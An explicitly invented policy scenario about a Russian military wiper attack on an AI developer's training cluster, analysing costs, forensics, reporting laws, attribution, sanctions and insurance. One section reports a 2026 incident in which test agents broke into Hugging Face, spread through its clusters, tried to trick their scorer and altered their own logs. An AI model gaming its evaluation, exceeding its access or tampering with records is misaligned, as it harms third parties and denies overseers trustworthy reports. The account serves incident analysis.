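This scenario is invented, including the company and most of the figures. On Monday 1 February 2027, a wiper disables the 50,000 chips in Texas that a large American developer rents to train its models. It also spreads to a site near Frankfurt that runs the company's models for European customers. Officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 released it, but nobody outside Russia knows that yet. The company restores the German site after four days and resumes training after 12, from a copy of the unfinished model saved six hours before the attack.

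### What the attack costs

At a round $3 per chip per hour, 12 idle days would cost $43.2 million, but current prices are higher. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives November medians of $3.26 an hour for a reserved H100, an older Nvidia chip, and $5.02 for the newer B300. The table uses the B300 price because a developer training a leading model in 2027 would more likely use something like that chip. The figures for sales and rebuilding are guesses.

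| Loss | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 50,000 chips × 288 hours × $5.02 | $72.3 million |
| Repeating lost work | 50,000 chips × 6 hours × $5.02 | $1.5 million |
| Lost European sales | 4 days × $2 million | $8 million |
| Investigation and rebuilding | Lump sum | $6 million |
| Total | | $87.8 million |

The total depends mostly on the chip price. At the B300's on-demand rate of $9.32, the idle chips alone would cost $134.2 million, but a large customer may have negotiated a much lower rate. Renting replacements would be difficult, since Sarı found only 10% of B300 listings confirmed as available. The total leaves out whatever the company loses by releasing its next model 12 days late.

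According to American prosecutors' figures, this is about 40 times what the Heritage Valley hospitals spent on recovering from NotPetya and about a fifth of what FedEx spent. It is less than 1% of NotPetya's estimated worldwide cost of $10 billion. The attack also caused no patient to miss an operation. Governments would have reason to take the attack seriously, but they would feel less public pressure to respond than after a blackout.

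### The first days

Every idle day costs the company about $6 million in unused chips, so its engineers want to erase the damaged machines and start again, which would also erase the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to make full copies of the few machines that controlled the cluster, plus a sample of the thousands of nearly identical servers, and let the engineers rebuild the rest.

Some evidence disappears quickly. Restarting a computer clears its memory, which may hold the only readable copy of the malware, and cloud providers delete old traffic records. The company also needs to log who handled each copy of the evidence, because prosecutors may have to convince a jury that nobody altered it. Before training resumes, the company should check the saved model against a digital fingerprint recorded earlier, in case the wiper was a distraction from a less noticeable change to the weights.

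The company calls the FBI on the first day so that agents can start securing records held elsewhere. They may also recognise equipment that the GRU has used before. In Germany the company calls the police and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It has no site in Britain, but it contacts the NCSC because the centre has long experience with Unit 74455.

Warning other AI developers could create legal problems for the company. A 2015 law protects American companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, but a stopgap keeps those protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If Congress lets them lapse, the company's lawyers may want to review every warning before it goes out, which would give the GRU more time to try the same method on a competitor.

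### Which authorities the company must tell

The strictest deadlines are European, and the American laws written specifically for advanced AI probably don't apply.

| Rule | Deadline | Does the attack trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report a month later | Yes, if the company counts as a cloud provider |
| EU: data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours | Yes, if the loss of personal data, such as stored conversations, puts people at risk |
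| New York: RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not |
| California: SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not unless the company's own AI was involved |
| US: incident reporting law of 2022 (CIRCIA) | 72 hours | Not until the final rule takes effect, and perhaps not then |

It is unsettled whether a developer that sells access to its models is a cloud provider under NIS2, but the reporting threshold for cloud providers is low. An incident qualifies if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The company would have 24 hours to decide, so its lawyers would be wise to report the incident before resolving whether the definition covers it.

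California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Tampering with model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in an incident where a frontier model does something like launch a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the GRU destroyed a $2 billion training run, the developer would not have to report it if nobody was hurt and no frontier model did the damage.

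Lawmakers chose this narrow scope, limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). But no injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must materially increase catastrophic risk. So if the company's own agents had released the wiper and hidden it, the company might have to tell the state within 15 days. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records law but lets state officials pass them to the federal government.

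New York's law takes effect a month before the scenario begins and has the shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states define catastrophic risk the same way, so the wiper would probably fall outside New York's law too. Even a required report can be brief. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the required contents as the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

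The federal rule under CIRCIA was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law is meant for companies in the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, but Covington warns in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the final rule could change the scope considerably. Companies can report voluntarily in the meantime, and CISA can protect their reports from public disclosure.

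If the company is publicly traded, it also has to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the loss is material, under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023.

Reporting can expose the company to questions about its own conduct. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from tampering. If the GRU got in through a weakness the company had said it had fixed, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

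### Criminals, insiders and the company's own agents

In the scenario, the wiper leaves a note demanding $20 million. Investigators find that paying would not recover any files, as with NotPetya. This makes it unlikely that ordinary criminals were responsible, though they could have written faulty ransomware by mistake.

The hackers used the account of an engineer in Texas. She is a suspect for several days, until network records show that someone logged in with her password through a hijacked router in Brazil while she was working in the office. An insider could still have sold the password, so the FBI keeps investigating that possibility.

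The company also has to rule out its own AI agents, as a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, showed in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole attack. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its servers, and the intruders had then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had told the police, but it did not know which model was behind the agents or who was running them. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified no culprit.

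The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them on hacking problems, a few of which may have been unsolvable. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

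OpenAI had not noticed its agents' role in the break-in when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led it to evidence of that role the next day, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. If it had not found that evidence, outsiders might well have suspected a foreign state, because hackers linked to Russian intelligence were also using AI models to attack organisations.

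A developer investigating its own agents can't rely on their logs alone, because the agents may have altered them. OpenAI's agents had tampered with the records of their actions, including transcripts of earlier activity. The company in the scenario therefore uses records that its agents couldn't edit, such as those kept by its cloud provider. These records show that no agent had access to the administrator account used to spread the wiper to Frankfurt.

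Choosing an AI model to help with the analysis is also difficult. Hugging Face first tried commercial models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. For an AI developer, using its own model to investigate agents built on that same model would be a poor way of clearing those agents, so it should have an independent model ready before it needs one.

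### Naming Russia

In the third week, a security firm announces that the wiper resembles others used by Sandworm (Unit 74455). The firm is right, but ESET made a similar announcement about the attack on Poland's energy system, which governments later blamed on the FSB. A cautious government would wait for evidence from the servers and accounts the hackers used.

The company's own opinion about who attacked it should count for little. It has a reason to blame the GRU, because a breach by Russian military intelligence is less embarrassing than one blamed on a stolen password. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because its insurer might use an attribution against it. The company can help most by letting investigators publish the technical evidence.

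Washington and Berlin can blame Russia early without naming an agency, or wait until they are confident which unit was responsible. The table applies the delays in earlier cases to the scenario. Each delay runs from the day of the attack or, in the Hague case, from the day the Dutch stopped it.

| Step | Earlier case | Delay in days | Same delay in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming Russia | Leipzig drone, August 2026 | 28 | March 2027 |
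| Blaming Russia | Satellite modems, February 2022 | 75 | April 2027 |
| Blaming Russian military intelligence | WhisperGate, January 2022 | 117 | May 2027 |
| Blaming the FSB's Centre 16 | Polish energy system, December 2025 | 196 | August 2027 |
| Blaming the Russian military | NotPetya, June 2017 | 233 | September 2027 |
| US sanctions | NotPetya | 261 | October 2027 |
| EU sanctions | NotPetya | 1,129 | March 2030 |
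| US charges | GRU team in The Hague, April 2018 | 174 | July 2027 |
| US charges against officers | WhisperGate | 966 | September 2029 |
| US charges | NotPetya | 1,210 | May 2030 |

Finding the culprit accounts for only part of these delays. About two weeks after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, American officials were telling reporters that Unit 74455 was responsible, according to Just Security. The official accusation and the charges came 983 days after the attack. In the Polish case, investigators published their technical findings within about a month. Britain and the EU's member states made their accusation more than five months later. They announced sanctions the same day, when, according to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026), France also prepared to summon Russia's envoy.

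Poland's allies also had more reason to pay attention. The Record reported that a senior Polish minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout, and a stalled training run is harder to explain to voters. But the scenario includes an outage in Germany, and the German government quickly blamed Russia for the Leipzig drone. A realistic guess is that Germany blames Russia in the spring of 2027 and a group of allies names the GRU between May and September.

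Waiting for more signatories gives the statement more weight but takes longer, and ministers may soften the wording to win over a reluctant government. The United States, where most of the damage occurred, would be the hardest signatory to do without. The current administration has publicly linked the GRU to hacking, but it has left recent sanctions on the agency to the Europeans. If it stayed silent, the allies would be blaming Russia for an attack in Texas when Washington had not.

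### Listing and charging the officers

Once governments have named the GRU, each can decide whether to sanction the people involved. The US Treasury has already blocked the whole agency, so the United States only has to decide whether to add individual officers and the suppliers who rented them servers. Former American officials told RUSI they preferred naming individuals because a group can dissolve or change its name.

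Britain could act alone, but it would probably wait for its allies, because British officials at the same meeting thought sanctions by one country were unlikely to have much effect. The risk is that each government waits indefinitely for another to go first.

Germany would be the natural country to propose names for EU sanctions, since the attack hit a site on its territory. RUSI credits Germany and Estonia with pushing through earlier cyber listings after attacks on their own institutions. The company could help persuade the other 26 governments by letting Germany show them the company's technical findings instead of secret intelligence.

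March 2030 is probably too pessimistic an estimate for EU sanctions, because the cyber regime now exists. The EU first used it about 14 months after creating it, and the same delay would put a listing in April 2028, just before the present legal framework expires that May. Ministers would probably extend the framework, as they have before. The more serious problem is that nobody in Moscow may connect a sanction in 2028 with something a unit did in early 2027. Former officials at RUSI's meeting warned that late sanctions can become detached from the behaviour they are meant to address.

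American charges would probably take two and a half years or more, unless the hackers left equipment behind as the team in The Hague did. The usual five-year limit for bringing charges would run out in about February 2032.

Prosecutors would also have to decide what to keep secret. Publishing charges against officers in Moscow does little to reduce the chance of arresting them, since they were unlikely to travel anyway. But if investigators identify a Russian civilian who rented servers for the attack and takes holidays in Thailand, prosecutors would do better to charge him separately and keep that indictment sealed, even if this leaves a gap in the public account of the attack. An early sanctions announcement naming him would alert him to the risk of travelling, so prosecutors and the Treasury need to talk first.

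If a suspect were arrested, the company's engineers might have to testify, and the defence could ask for details of the cluster and the unreleased model. A judge can limit who sees such material, but the company may still worry about disclosure when the FBI first asks for help.

### How an attribution can hurt the victim

The American drug maker Merck spent more than five years fighting its insurers over NotPetya. The worm had disabled about 40,000 Merck computers, and the company put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck's property policies covered "all risks", but they excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. The insurers refused to pay on the grounds that NotPetya was a Russian government attack, and Western governments had said much the same.

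Merck won in a New Jersey court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023, when about $700 million of cover was still in dispute. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that an attack spread through civilian accounting software didn't qualify. The state's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, before it ruled.

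In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members that from 31 March 2023 their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy also had to set out how the insurer and the policyholder would decide whether a state was responsible.

Insurers can exclude more than that minimum. The strictest London market model clause excludes losses from any cyber operation by a state, however small. Some of the clauses also refer to official attribution by the government of the country where the damaged computers are. Under those clauses, an American statement would matter most for the cluster in Texas and a German one for the site near Frankfurt.

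The company in the scenario should still be covered under the Lloyd's minimum, because the United States can function without one training cluster. Under the strictest clause, the company could lose its whole claim if a joint statement blamed the GRU. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and the statement would give it evidence it might have struggled to find by itself.

Government silence would only partly protect the company, since an insurer can also use a security firm's findings. But the company would want the claim settled before September, while the insurer would have a reason to wait. The company might also become slower to hand evidence to the FBI. It could avoid much of this trouble by checking the exclusion when it buys the policy.

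### What the company gets back

Suppose the company has a cyber insurance policy that pays up to $50 million after the company covers the first $5 million. How much it recovers depends on how the policy treats losses from idle chips and attacks by states.

| Result of the claim | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all the losses | $50 million | $37.8 million |
| It covers everything except the idle chips | $10.5 million | $77.3 million |
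| It excludes the attack as a state operation | Nothing | $87.8 million |

The middle result is quite likely even if nobody blames Russia. Business interruption insurance usually replaces lost income, and a cluster training an unreleased model doesn't earn any. The company could argue that the policy should cover the rent it had to keep paying, but an explicit clause would be safer.

The developer should not expect compensation from the people responsible. An American court can order a convicted hacker to compensate his victims, but the officers are in Russia. Freezing an officer's bank account does not transfer the money to the developer, and a lawsuit against the Russian state would probably fail because of state immunity.

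The company recovers its model but has to repeat six hours of training. The FBI may also tell it how the hackers got in, long before any indictment makes that public. Some European customers may have moved to another provider during the four-day outage, and competitors have had 12 more days of training.
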